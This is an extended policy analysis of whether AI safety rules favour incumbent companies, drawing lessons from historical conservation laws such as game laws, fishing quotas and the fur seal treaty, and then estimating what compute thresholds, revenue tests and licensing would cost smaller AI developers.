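Microsoft's 2023 plan is the clearest example of a rule that could keep rivals out. Google's conduct in 2026 is the next closest. It backed an antitrust exemption and an industry-funded regulator that could not freely block its models, though it also endorsed open-weight models, which points the other way. OpenAI asked for licences in 2023 and then opposed the most important bill that would have bound it, which fits the prediction of weak rules much better than the prediction of rules that keep rivals out. Meta has resisted nearly every rule, so the charge that incumbents want regulation does not apply to it, but its spending on elections fits the prediction of weak rules very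 well.

Anthropic's motives are the hardest to judge, because a sincere company and a calculating one could both have acted as it did. It supported SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, which bind it and few others, and it has asked for powers that no rival except Microsoft has endorsed. A company that mainly wanted to burden start-ups would have chosen other bills. But Anthropic also helped to soften SB 1047, and it wants antitrust relief that would let the leading companies slow down together.

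Some records would make it clearer which companies wanted the rules. American lobbying reports list the bills a company discussed with Congress but not which side it took, so the marked-up drafts that companies sent to Wiener, Hochul's office and the sponsors of the antitrust bill would be better evidence than speeches. Notes from the European workshops would show whether the code changed after company requests. Trade associations could disclose which members asked them to oppose a bill, since a company can praise a rule in public while its association fights it. The strongest evidence would be companies' internal estimates of what a rule would cost them and their smaller rivals. The consumers' lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI might make some of those estimates public, if a judge lets it go far enough that the companies have to hand over documents.

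## What happened to hunters and fishers under earlier conservation alliances

Companies may keep their estimates of what AI rules would cost them private for years, and the rules are too recent to have shut many people out for good. Conservation laws are old enough that historians, economists and judges have studied who lost. In several American cases, people who wanted to save a wild animal joined people who made money from it. The resulting laws let some hunters or fishers continue and made others stop.

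### Sport hunters, bird protectors and a gun company

By the late nineteenth century, market hunters, who killed animals to sell the meat, hides or feathers, had wiped out game across much of the United States. William Hornaday ran the Bronx Zoo and was one of the fiercest campaigners for game laws. In *Our Vanishing Wild Life* (1913), he printed a photograph of the last living passenger pigeon next to a claim from 1857 that the species would take care of itself.

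Sport hunters and bird protectors were often the same people. George Bird Grinnell, who published the hunting magazine *Forest and Stream*, founded the first Audubon Society to protect birds. According to Linda Hall Library's *Drawn from Nature*, the society had 18,000 members within a year and ran out of money within three years. A year after founding it, Grinnell helped Theodore Roosevelt start the Boone and Crockett Club for big-game hunters. Their main commercial opponent was the hat trade, which wanted feathers. EBSCO's *National Audubon Society Is Established* credits a later Audubon leader's campaign with helping to pass the Lacey Act of 1900, which limited interstate trade in plumage.

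Gun makers, unlike hatters, needed enough birds to survive each year for hunting to continue. *The Audubon Society Crisis of 100 Years Ago this Month* (Greg's History Blog, 2011) describes how the Winchester Repeating Arms Company tried to join the movement. In March 1911 it approached Hornaday, who had campaigned against pump-action and automatic shotguns for nearly ten years. He would take its money only if it limited those guns to two rounds. Winchester refused and turned to the National Association of Audubon Societies, whose board agreed on 2 June to accept $25,000 a year.

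Hornaday leaked the deal, and it was on the front page of the *New York Herald* the next day. Gifford Pinchot, the most famous conservationist in the country, threatened to resign his membership. Grinnell, who sat on the board, thought three people and two newspapers were behind the fuss. But the association's secretary, T. Gilbert Pearson, lost his nerve, and the board turned down the money two weeks after accepting it. Pearson had told the press that the offer came without conditions, but he then told a colleague that it had conditions he could no longer meet.

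That summer Winchester founded the American Game Protection and Propagation Association and hired an associate of Grinnell's, John Burnham, to run it. Hornaday and Burnham fought over wildlife policy for the next two decades and split the movement. Hornaday failed to get his limits on repeating guns through the New York legislature. Refusing the money protected the Audubon association's reputation but did not keep the gun company out of conservation politics.

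The gun makers' own answer to overhunting was to shorten the season, reduce the number of birds each hunter could take and enforce the law. All three measures save birds without stopping anyone from buying a repeating shotgun. Much like Yandle's bootleggers, the gun makers backed rules that suited their business. A shorter season hardly affects a lawyer who hunts on three weekends in November, but it may deprive a farm family of part of its winter meat.

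Some wildlife recovered. White-tailed deer, scarce in 1900, became common again, though the passenger pigeon died out in 1914. Market hunters lost their trade and got nothing in return. Rural people who hunted for food now had to obey seasons and limits that sportsmen had designed for recreational hunting.

### The ban on immigrants' guns

Pennsylvania went further in May 1909, when its legislature made it illegal for foreign-born residents who had not become citizens to kill any wild bird or animal, except in defence of people or property. To that end, it also forbade them to own shotguns or rifles, with a penalty of $25 and the loss of the gun. The law's declared aim, according to the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Commonwealth v. Patsone* (1911), was to give wild birds and game more protection.

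Pennsylvania fined Patsone, an Italian resident, for having a shotgun. He lost in the state courts and then in the US Supreme Court, in *Patsone v. Pennsylvania* (1914). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a state could single out the class of people "from whom the evil mainly is to be feared", even if others did the same thing and went unpunished. He thought that whether foreigners were the main threat to game was a matter of local experience, and that the Court should be very slow to tell a legislature it was wrong. He cited no figures, but wrote, "If we might trust popular speech in some states, it was right."

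Holmes also relied on Justice Edward White's 1896 opinion in *Edward M. Geer v. State of Connecticut* for the principle that a state may keep its wild game for its own citizens. White, who had become chief justice by 1914, dissented in Patsone's case without giving a reason. The Court eventually overruled *Geer* too, but too late to help anyone whose gun Pennsylvania had taken.

The statute applied to anyone who was not a citizen, regardless of what they had shot. An Italian miner without citizenship broke the law by keeping a shotgun, even if he never fired it, while a citizen who killed twice the legal number of grouse faced the ordinary game laws. The miner could escape the ban by becoming a citizen, which took at least five years.

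### Two histories of the same laws

The historian John Reiger defended the sport hunters in *American Sportsmen and the Origins of Conservation* (1975). He argued that they had organised to protect wildlife before the foresters and officials who usually get the credit, and that their code of conduct set them apart from people who killed for profit. The Boone and Crockett Club's *Where Hunting Happens, Conservation Happens* makes the same case more simply, saying that "a handful of influential hunters decided to end the slaughter". The club is praising its own founders, but the achievements it lists are impressive, and include the expansion of Yellowstone and the creation of Glacier National Park.

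Karl Jacoby's *Crimes Against Nature* (2001) describes how new conservation laws turned people who already lived in or near the Adirondacks, Yellowstone and the Grand Canyon into poachers, thieves and trespassers for hunting, cutting wood and gathering food as they had by custom. Jacoby argues that many of these communities had their own rules about what a person could fairly take. Louis Warren's *The Hunter's Game* (1997) covers Pennsylvania, where somebody murdered a game warden in 1906 in a district of Italian quarry workers. In Warren's account, game that neighbours had controlled became the property of a wider public, and sport hunters and tourists influenced that public's decisions far more than quarry workers did.

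Reiger explains who got the laws passed, and Jacoby and Warren explain whom the laws harmed. Both accounts can be right. They disagree about whether the harm was necessary, and the answer varies from law to law. Killing deer for food reduces a herd just as killing them for sale does, so where few animals were left, some limit on local hunters was probably unavoidable. The ban on immigrants' guns is much harder to defend, because a limit on every hunter's kill would have protected the same birds without singling out immigrants.

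### A closed season in the Arctic

In 1916 the United States signed a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, to protect birds that migrate between the United States and Canada. Congress put it into effect in 1918. Burnham's association, sport hunters and bird protectors had all wanted federal protection for these birds. The treaty ended market hunting, allowed regulated sport hunting of ducks and other game birds, and closed the hunting season from 11 March to 31 August.

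A ban on spring and summer hunting suited sportsmen in most of the United States, who hunt in autumn. In northern Alaska, the birds arrive in spring, and many leave before the autumn season is fully under way. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, the negotiators did not take into account the spring and summer harvest that northern peoples had relied on for thousands of years after winters with little food. Northern peoples continued to hunt illegally in spring.

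In 1961 federal officers began to enforce the ban at Barrow, an Iñupiat town on the Arctic coast. NRA Family's *Throwback Thursday* describes the protest that followed, the Barrow Duck-In. The morning after the community decided to act, 138 men, women and children came forward to be arrested, more than the government could process there. Sadie Neakok, the local magistrate and herself Iñupiat, said that the treaty had "made criminals of all our people". Michael Burwell's *Hunger Knows No Law* quotes Eben Hopson, the area's state senator, calling his people's life "one of continuous hunting for meat".

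Congress had apparently tried to help earlier, with a 1925 statute that authorised subsistence hunting of migratory birds in Alaska. But the Ninth Circuit held in *Alaska Fish & Wildlife Fed'n & Outdoor Council, Inc. v. Dunkle* (1987) that the 1925 statute did not override the 1918 act, so the closed season still applied. The governments then had to amend the treaty, along with a similar one with Mexico. The Senate approved both amendments in 1997, and the first rules for a legal spring and summer hunt took effect in July 2003, 42 years after the protest and 87 years after the treaty.

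The eventual remedy was fairly generous. Permanent residents of eligible areas may hunt in spring, whatever their race, though Anchorage and most places on the road system are generally excluded. The amended treaty with Canada also requires management bodies that give Indigenous Alaskans a meaningful role in managing the birds. According to the Pacific Flyway Council, the resulting body was formed in 2000 and includes Native representatives from ten regions alongside federal and state officials.

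Northern hunters kept hunting in spring for most of those 87 years, and the treaty still ended the market hunting that had alarmed its drafters. This suggests that exempting these hunters in 1916 would have done the birds little harm. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some geese that nest in western Alaska declined sharply before the 1980s, and wildlife managers partly blamed hunting. But a legal hunt with limits would have been easier to control than an illegal one.

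### Shares in the halibut

The third alliance was looser. In the 1980s regulators and economists worried about waste in Alaska's halibut and sablefish fisheries, and owners of fishing boats stood to receive a valuable asset if regulators addressed it with individual fishing quotas. Some environmentalists approved, and Environmental Defense Fund's *United States Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fixed Gear Individual Fishing Quota Program* praises the outcome. Others objected to such quotas, and *Big Business Take Over of US Fisheries* (1995) warned that a similar scheme for clams had put a third of the fishery's workers out of a job within two years.

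Regulators had limited the total catch, but anyone could compete for a share, so each owner had a reason to buy a faster boat and fish harder before the others used up the limit. The halibut season shrank to a few days, in which the fleet caught about 43 million pounds. Crews fished in bad weather, boats lost gear on crowded grounds, and processors received so much fish at once that they had to freeze most of it.

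The new system began in 1995. Each person who qualified received a permanent share of the fishery, which determined how many pounds they could land each year. Someone with one thousandth of the shares in an area with a limit of 20 million pounds could land 20,000 pounds at any time during a long season. To qualify, a person had to have owned or leased a boat that landed halibut or sablefish in 1988, 1989 or 1990. Share size depended on landings between 1984 and 1990. Holders could sell their shares, within limits, and anyone who hadn't qualified had to buy shares.

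The government gave the shares away. Crew members received none, even if they had fished for decades. Regulators explained that owners and leaseholders had put up the capital and taken the financial risk, and that each crew member's catch would be hard to document.

People left out of the allocation sued. In *Alliance Against IFQs v. Brown*, Judge Andrew Kleinfeld (1996) upheld the system for a federal appeals court, but he called the case "troubling" and wrote that "perfectly innocent people" had suffered great economic harm. One plaintiff had fished for halibut in 1975, every year from 1977 to 1987, and again in 1992, but had fished for salmon elsewhere during the three qualifying years and so received no shares. Kleinfeld wrote that some people who did receive shares had probably never fished and had invested in boats for the tax benefits.

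The law required the government to consider "present participation" in the fishery, but by the time it issued the final rule in November 1993, the qualifying years were three to five years in the past. Part of the delay was the government's fault, because it took 379 days to issue a rule that the statute required within 110. Kleinfeld still accepted the old cutoff because a later one would have encouraged people to buy boats and overfish to earn a larger share, worsening the original problem.

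He also wrote that the choice would affect later generations, because even in 2005, if the system lasted that long, the shares would depend on fishing done before 1991. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1997. In March 2026, federal officials issued the *2026 Individual Fishing Quota (IFQ) Permits for the Halibut and Sablefish fishery* (2026) to the original shareholders or to whoever had since bought their shares.

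### What happened to the crews and villages

The quotas achieved the regulators' main goals. The season now lasts more than eight months, fishers have rarely exceeded their limits, and the Environmental Defense Fund reports that overfishing has ended. But the total catch limits fell in later years, so the stocks did not simply grow after the race to fish ended.

*The Pacific Halibut, Hippoglossus stenolepis, and Sablefish, Anoplopoma fimbria, Individual Fishing Quota*, by Szymkowiak, Marrinan and Kasperski, is the fullest account of who lost. Two of them work for the federal fisheries agency and the third for the council that designed the quota system. They compared the three years before 1995 with the years up to 2014 and found that the number of boats had fallen by 73 percent for halibut and 67 percent for sablefish. Several thousand crew jobs probably disappeared. The researchers can't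 say how much of this the quotas caused, because other things changed in the same years and nobody had kept records of the crews.

Because records were lacking, researchers had to ask people directly. Eighteen fishers at a workshop told them that the remaining crew had steadier work and usually earned more in a season, and that the work seemed safer. But with fewer jobs, crews had less bargaining power and received a smaller percentage of what the catch sold for. Losing a job in the halibut fishery did not always mean leaving fishing. The FAO, the United Nations' food agency, reports that boat owners who landed halibut in the late 1980s earned less than a quarter of their fishing income from it.

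The people who received free shares had a lasting advantage because they could borrow against them to buy more, while newcomers had to find the money elsewhere. Share prices also rose substantially from the early 2000s. The rules required owners to be on board, which was supposed to keep shares in the hands of working fishers. Many of the original recipients had employed skippers before 1995, and regulators exempted most original recipients so they could continue their usual business. But the exemption also covered shares they bought later, so they could hire skippers for those too. Hired skippers landed 13 percent of the halibut in 1995 and 46 percent in 2010. The share owner typically kept 50 to 60 percent of the money from the fish, and the skipper paid for fuel and crew out of the rest.

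Before 1995, remote communities without a road connection or commercial flights received about a quarter of the halibut and 45 percent of the sablefish. By the late 2000s they received almost none. With a long season, buyers could sell halibut fresh, and they wanted it landed where a plane or truck could collect it. The designers had partly foreseen this. Some villagers also sold their shares, which carried the fishing rights.

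In 2004 regulators allowed non-profit groups in small villages on the Gulf of Alaska to buy shares on behalf of their communities. Few managed to, because shares already cost more than most villages could afford.

### The villages that got a share at the start

Villages on the Bering Sea did better because they organised before the government finished dividing up the fish. Local leaders were alarmed that the industrial fleet was about to receive permanent rights to the surrounding sea. In 1992 the government set aside part of the catch, generally about 10 percent, for what are now 65 small and mostly Indigenous communities, through the Western Alaska Community Development Quota program. The program began with pollock and added halibut and sablefish in 1995. The communities formed six non-profit groups to manage the quota, and the National Academies' *The Community Development Quota Program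 in Alaska* (1999) reports that these groups then went into partnership with established fishing companies. The groups could lease their quota but not sell it.

*Long-term effects of group rights to fisheries* (Berman 2024) uses confidential census records from 1990 to 2016 to compare Native residents of the program's 65 communities with similar people in nearby villages that did not qualify, often because they were more than 50 miles from the Bering Sea. The study measures how much the gap between the two groups changed after the program began. On average, individual earnings rose 47 percent more in the participating communities, with a plausible range of 6 to 104 percent. Total income rose 11 percent more, and the odds of living in poverty fell by about 18 percent.

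The participating villages started out poorer than their neighbours, and the program brought their poverty rate down to the same level but no lower. It did not raise the number of people with college degrees, although most of the groups pay for scholarships. Berman could not rule out that some other change affecting only the Bering Sea coast explained the results. Still, his study provides the best evidence from these cases that redress can work when the people at risk of exclusion get a share of the resource.

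The program's benefits have not been evenly spread. Coastal Villages Region Fund serves 35 percent of the program's population but holds only 24 percent of the program's pollock, according to a report that the group itself commissioned and that Saving Seafood, a fishing industry news site, describes. The group also has large businesses. The Pulitzer Center reports that it spent $32.4 million on a fish-processing plant in the village of Platinum, and that local fisheries still often struggled, even with heavy subsidies.

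The six groups have since become part of the industry and now control almost a third of the Bering Sea pollock quota, according to KUCB's *Many Western Alaska stakeholders seek stricter limits on trawl fleet* (2026). Pollock boats also catch chum salmon by accident, and salmon runs have fallen so low that people in parts of western Alaska are no longer allowed to fish for salmon to eat. Research points to climate change as the main cause of the decline. In February 2026, when regulators considered a hard limit on the accidental salmon catch, most of the people worst affected supported it. The head of one quota group warned that the limit could endanger about 70 percent of the community program's funding. Some villages depend on both salmon and the pollock money, and a woman who had fled a typhoon in one of them testified against cutting the quota.

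### The treaty that paid for an exclusion

Fur seals breed on a few islands in the North Pacific. Around 1900, the governments that owned the islands killed seals there for their skins, while Canadian and Japanese crews hunted the same herds at sea. In 1911 the United States, Britain, Japan and Russia signed the *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals*, which banned sealing at sea. They promised to close their ports to ships that broke the ban and to keep out skins without an official mark.

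The countries that gave up the most received compensation. Each year the United States would give Canada and Japan 15 percent each of the skins from its islands. Each share would be at least 1,000 skins in any year when skins were taken there for sale, and in years with no such killing the United States would pay each country $10,000. It also advanced $200,000 each to Britain and Japan, to be deducted from later skins. Russia made a similar offer from its own islands, and Japan agreed to share the skins from the island it controlled.

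The herds recovered over the following decades. Sealing at sea had been wasteful because hunters lost many of the seals they shot, and they also killed nursing mothers, whose pups then starved. Once it stopped, the islands could supply enough skins for every government to benefit from the bargain.

The convention also exempted Indigenous hunters on the coasts, whom the bird treaty left out five years later. They could keep hunting at sea without firearms, in canoes that carried no more than five people and were moved by paddles, oars or sails. They could not work for anyone else or contract to sell the skins. The exemption protected their traditional hunting but kept them from making a living in newer ways, since a hunter who used a rifle or took a job on a sealing ship lost it.

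The payments went to governments, which the convention did not require to share the money with the crews who had lost their work. The Unangan people, who killed the seals on the American Pribilof Islands, fared worse. Berman notes that the United States kept them in a form of servitude, harvesting seals, through most of the twentieth century. They appear in the convention as "natives on the islands" who may need seals for food, clothing and boat skins.

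### What carries over to AI

Allocation by past position could happen in AI, especially under Amodei's proposal that companies agree to limit the rate of progress, because an industry-wide limit has to be divided among companies. If each company's allowance depended on the computing it used in 2026, the leading companies would receive something very like halibut shares, and a company founded in 2028 would have to buy an allowance from one of them or operate without one.

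Choosing a cutoff date would be awkward in the same way. A past date leaves out newcomers who have done nothing wrong, like the plaintiff who had spent three years fishing for salmon. A future date gives everyone a reason to train the largest model they can before then, which is the race the rule is meant to stop. Regulators could avoid much of this by selling allowances that expire after a few years. The halibut regulators gave away permanent allowances, so the first holders kept most of the value when they sold them.

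Favours to incumbents can also grow. A rule might let companies keep selling existing models without a new review, much as the original owners of fishing shares could keep hiring skippers. That privilege ends when the models are out of date if lawmakers attach it to those models, but it may spread to every later model a company makes if they attach it to the company.

Exemptions for outsiders worked best when they came at the start. The Bering Sea villages received a share in the same years as the fleet, while the Gulf villages had to wait nine years and then pay. The comparison is imperfect because the Gulf villages got a right to buy, while the Bering Sea villages got the fish itself. But the delay partly explains that difference, since by 2004 any free share would have had to come from somebody who already owned it. The treaty exemption for northern hunters took even longer because two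 countries had to agree to reopen the text. An exemption left out of an international agreement on AI could be just as slow to add.

People who lose from a rule are also easy to leave out when nobody has counted them. The regulators refused shares to crew members partly because the crews could not document their catch, and twenty years later researchers still had no data on what the crews had lost. People who download an open-weight model often leave no record of how they use it. To learn whom a rule would hurt, a legislature could survey small developers and laboratories before passing it, and again a few years later.

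Courts are unlikely to help much. Holmes and Kleinfeld, writing 82 years apart about very different rules, both upheld the exclusion and said that judges should not second-guess the government's reasons. People left out of an AI rule would probably do better to seek changes while lawmakers are still writing it.

### Where the comparison fails

When one boat catches a halibut, no other boat can catch it. Hunting and fishing deplete birds and fish, which is the strongest reason to limit how many people may take them. Ten thousand people can download the same AI model's weights without using them up, so this argument for closing a fishery to newcomers doesn't apply to AI. Someone who wants to restrict entry to AI has to show a different kind of harm, such as misuse, an accident or a race between developers.

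It is also much harder to tell whether a restriction on AI has worked. Biologists can count seals, and the 1911 convention let the United States suspend commercial killing without paying the other countries if the number on the American islands fell below 100,000. No one can count the disasters that an AI rule prevented, so excluded developers could wait a very long time before officials had enough evidence that the danger had passed to reopen the field.

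Compensation would also be harder to arrange for AI than it was for sealing. The ban on sealing at sea left more skins to share, and the governments could divide them by the barrel. A slower AI industry might produce higher profits for its leaders, as those who allege a cartel assume, and a law could give a share of those profits to the people it shut out. But the industry might also lose money, leaving nothing to divide. The closest thing to compensation in the recent bills was CalCompute, which failed along with SB 1047.

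The small-scale exemption is the feature that transfers least well to AI. Five people in a canoe could kill too few seals to threaten the herd, so the four governments could let them keep hunting. But even a company of five people could one day release a model that helps somebody make a pathogen.

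## What licences and compute thresholds cost smaller developers

California and New York exempt small AI companies from most of the duties in their frontier-model laws, although a very small company might one day build a dangerous model. The exemption comes from the *coverage test*, the full set of conditions (computation, revenue, spending) that determines whether a rule applies to a developer. Two laws with the same duties can affect a start-up very differently if their coverage tests differ.

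### Whom each rule covers

Every test below counts training computation. The EU's is the only one without a test of money as well.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Training computation | Money test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; duties for these models since August 2025 | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | None |
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in September 2024 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $100 million to train the model |
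| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, for the heavier duties only |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Same as SB 53 |
| Anthropic's proposal | Published in June 2026 | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion in AI research and development |
| FRONTIER Act (federal), July 2026 text | Introduced by Obernolte; Trahan has since revised it | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | For the middle tier, over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending across three years; for the top tier, over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |

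New York legislators replaced the RAISE Act's computing-based definition of a "large" developer with California's revenue test, according to MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

New York's rules still apply in part to a small firm that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a report on a model's intended uses, languages, types of output and restrictions by the time it releases the model. Most companies would write much of this for their customers anyway. Firms with revenue above $500 million must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how outside evaluators took part.

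The federal bills treat the smallest developers differently. The Great American AI Act, the draft that Trahan and Obernolte presented earlier in 2026, exempted any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced in July with Trahan's support, instead uses the $50 million figure to help decide who is a "large" developer and applies the basic duties to anyone who trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. A tiny company that trains such a model would have been exempt under the draft, but the new bill would require it to publish a report for each new model and tell the government about serious incidents.

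### A fixed cost, with and without a revenue test

Suppose testing, paperwork and an outside audit cost every covered developer $2 million a year. A firm with $10 million in revenue would spend 20 percent of it on compliance. A firm with $500 million would spend 0.4 percent, and one with $50 billion would spend 0.004 percent.

California's revenue test exempts the first firm from everything except the short report. For firms under the heavier duties, a compliance cost of $2 million a year would take at most 0.4 percent of revenue. The bill originally set the threshold at $100 million, where the same cost could have taken up to 2 percent. A California Assembly committee analysis lists the increase to $500 million among the changes that answered opponents' concerns. At the higher threshold, compliance would have to cost $25 million a year before it took 5 percent of any covered firm's revenue.

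Revenue is a rough guide to what an AI company can afford, because many start-ups rely on investors' money. For example, a laboratory with $5 billion from investors and nothing yet to sell would be covered by Anthropic's test, which requires either high revenue or high spending. It would escape SB 53's heavier duties and also those in the FRONTIER Act, which requires both. A safety advocate would see this as a gap in the FRONTIER Act, since the laboratory's models could be as dangerous as any other company's.

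Lawmakers who worry about start-ups may prefer to leave the gap in place. The smallest firm in FRONTIER's middle tier would have about $17 million a year in revenue and $333 million a year in AI spending. A $2 million cost would equal 12 percent of its revenue but only 0.6 percent of its spending. The share of spending seems the better measure of whether the firm could cope, as long as its investors keep funding it.

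Fines can be regressive too. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million per violation per day for breaking FRONTIER's reporting rules. Ten days at the maximum would equal a year's sales at the $10 million firm, while a company with $50 billion in annual sales takes in that much in about two hours. Amodei's June plan would tie penalties to global revenue and raise them for repeat offenders, which would be lighter for small firms and much harsher for Anthropic.

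### Published estimates

The $2 million figure is an illustration. Few estimates of what AI rules cost have been published, and the best ones cover other laws or earlier versions of the laws discussed here.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate by Laurer and colleagues that compliance with the EU's AI Act could take up to 17 percent of the total cost of an AI system. The Act was then a draft that put its main burdens on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and had no special rules for general-purpose models, so the estimate is weak evidence of what the developer of a 10²⁵ FLOP model now pays. The 17 percent is also an upper limit, and it doesn't show whether small firms would pay a larger share than big ones.

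Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, has been in force longer, so there is more evidence of what it costs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies of these costs and finds them smaller than the rhetoric on either side suggests. Frey and Presidente found that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1 percent. Demirer and colleagues found that firms stored 26 percent less data, but their total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent because data is a small part of what most firms spend on production.

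The firmest finding is that small firms bore the cost, while large ones gained from the market concentration that followed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that uniform duties burden smaller firms more, and it praises India's data law for reserving the heaviest duties for the largest processors of data. It also warns that the Indian government chooses which companies go into that tier and might use this power for other purposes. A published revenue threshold, such as $500 million, leaves officials less room to do that.

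The GDPR studies support the critics' view of uniform rules, but they are much weaker evidence that a tiered law such as SB 53 will have the same effect.

### When computation is the only test

When a threshold is set in FLOP, training a model that reaches it gets cheaper as the price of compute falls. If a chip performs 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 9.3 million chip-hours and costs about $19 million. At the same price, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $185 million.

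These assumptions are round numbers. The speed is a little under a third of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and large training runs rarely get close to that peak. Newer chips are faster and rent for more. The total leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, so a developer's full bill would be larger.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* uses an estimate that chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year. If the hourly price stayed at $2 and speed rose at that rate, the $19 million run would cost $11 million after one year and $2.5 million after four. A $2 million compliance bill would then add 80 percent to the cost of the run, up from 11 percent at the start. Rental prices for better chips would probably rise somewhat, so the cost of the run would fall more slowly than this, but it would still fall.

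In October 2026, David Sacks wrote that a draft bill by Anthropic "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November he said leading models now use about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold of 10²⁵, and that large laboratories could absorb the cost of the rules more easily than small ones.

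Sacks's arithmetic is right, but his conclusion depends on whether a rule has a financial test as well as a compute threshold. Under Anthropic's June proposal, a firm with $30 million in sales and $50 million in research spending would be exempt, however cheap chips became. If a bill dropped the financial test, Sacks's prediction would come true in a few years. His criticism fits the EU's AI Act better, because the Act has no revenue test. A European developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the compute threshold, but preparing that argument costs money.

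SB 1047's dollar test would have worked the other way, because the compute needed to reach it would have risen as chips improved. At the prices above, $100 million buys 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP today and would buy about 4 × 10²⁶ after four years of 1.65-fold annual gains. Cheaper compute would therefore never have brought small developers under the law. But each year, models as capable as those the law first covered would have become exempt because they cost less to make, and a safety advocate has little reason to think they would also have become safer.

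### How many models will cross the lines

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning forecast the number of frontier AI models by projecting how much computing the whole AI industry will use, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assume 40 percent of that computing goes to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the two years after that. They divide the training share between large and small models in the proportions they observed from 2017 to 2023.

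"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028", published in April 2025, forecasts a median of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent interval of 103 to 306. For 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the California and New York laws, the median is 81 and the interval is 45 to 148. At the time of publication, about 30 public models had crossed the lower threshold and two had crossed the higher one.

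Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, expects faster growth above the higher threshold, from about 30 models over 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 to more than 200 by the start of 2030. Both forecasts are probably too low because they draw on Epoch's list of "notable" models, which leaves out many obscure ones. The undercount matters most for models far below the frontier, the kind smaller developers are likely to train.

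The forecasts count models, and one developer can release several. If 81 models crossed the threshold and each developer had released five of them, the law would cover about 16 developers. Some models above a threshold also fall outside the law. The EU's rules don't cover a Chinese model that nobody offers in Europe, and it is unclear whether image and video generators count as general-purpose AI. But companies that adapt other people's models could increase the number of developers covered.

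Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, with no upward trend. This would almost entirely prevent the rules from reaching small developers as computing power gets cheaper. But it would also release older models from the rules once someone trained a model with more than ten times their compute, even if the older models could still help someone make a pathogen.

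### Hooker's criticism, and the replies

Sara Hooker, who then ran Cohere's research arm, published a broader criticism of compute thresholds in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She concluded that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

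Developers can make models more capable in ways that a count of training FLOP mostly misses. They can let a model reason at length before answering, or generate many answers and pick the best, and both methods use computation only when the model runs. They can also distil a smaller model from a larger one, or adapt an existing model, typically with less than 1 percent of the computation used to train the original.

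*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that if computing at the time of use can substitute for training, a model below the threshold may perform like one above it. The substitution has limits because performance levels off, and an old model given 100,000 times the usual computing might not be able to use most of it. Counting use as well would make the threshold depend on what each customer did with the model, which would be much harder for a regulator to check. The essay suggests keeping the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and adding a lower one that covers only some systems.

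The main reply to Hooker is that a compute threshold should not be expected to measure risk precisely. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls it one tool among many and rejects the debate over whether thresholds based on a model's abilities would be better, because regulators can use both. It proposes combining compute with ability tests or the number of users, and describes "effective compute" as promising. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom's advisers led, similarly concedes that a threshold is a compromise between what lawmakers care about and what they can measure.

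Hooker seems right that a fixed threshold will go out of date, and her critics seem right that a regulator needs some simple way to decide where to look first. The effect on small developers depends on which of her objections lawmakers act on. If the threshold covers too many harmless models, lawmakers can raise it, which would benefit small firms. But catching dangerous models that took little computing would require a lower threshold or a test of abilities, and small firms would lose their protection.

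The FRONTIER Act allows only the first remedy. A Commerce Department official would review the thresholds at least every two years, taking account of better algorithms, better chips, training costs and inflation, and could raise them but never lower them. European officials can move their threshold in either direction. California's legislators gave up flexibility by removing the attorney general's power to redefine which developers are covered. The state's technology department instead sends the legislature a yearly recommendation.

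### Why a licence costs more than a report

A developer that needs a licence has to wait for an answer before releasing a model, but it can publish a required report on the day of release. Washington has moved closer to licences in recent weeks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the MONITOR Act, which Senator Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

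Delay alone can bankrupt a small developer. A start-up with $12 million in the bank and expenses of $3 million a month would spend $9 million during a three-month review, more than four times the $2 million annual compliance bill. It would run out of money before a five-month review ended. Delay also shortens the time in which a new model can earn a premium. If rivals match the model within one to two years, as they commonly did in the period before *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared, a six-month wait uses up a quarter to half of that time.

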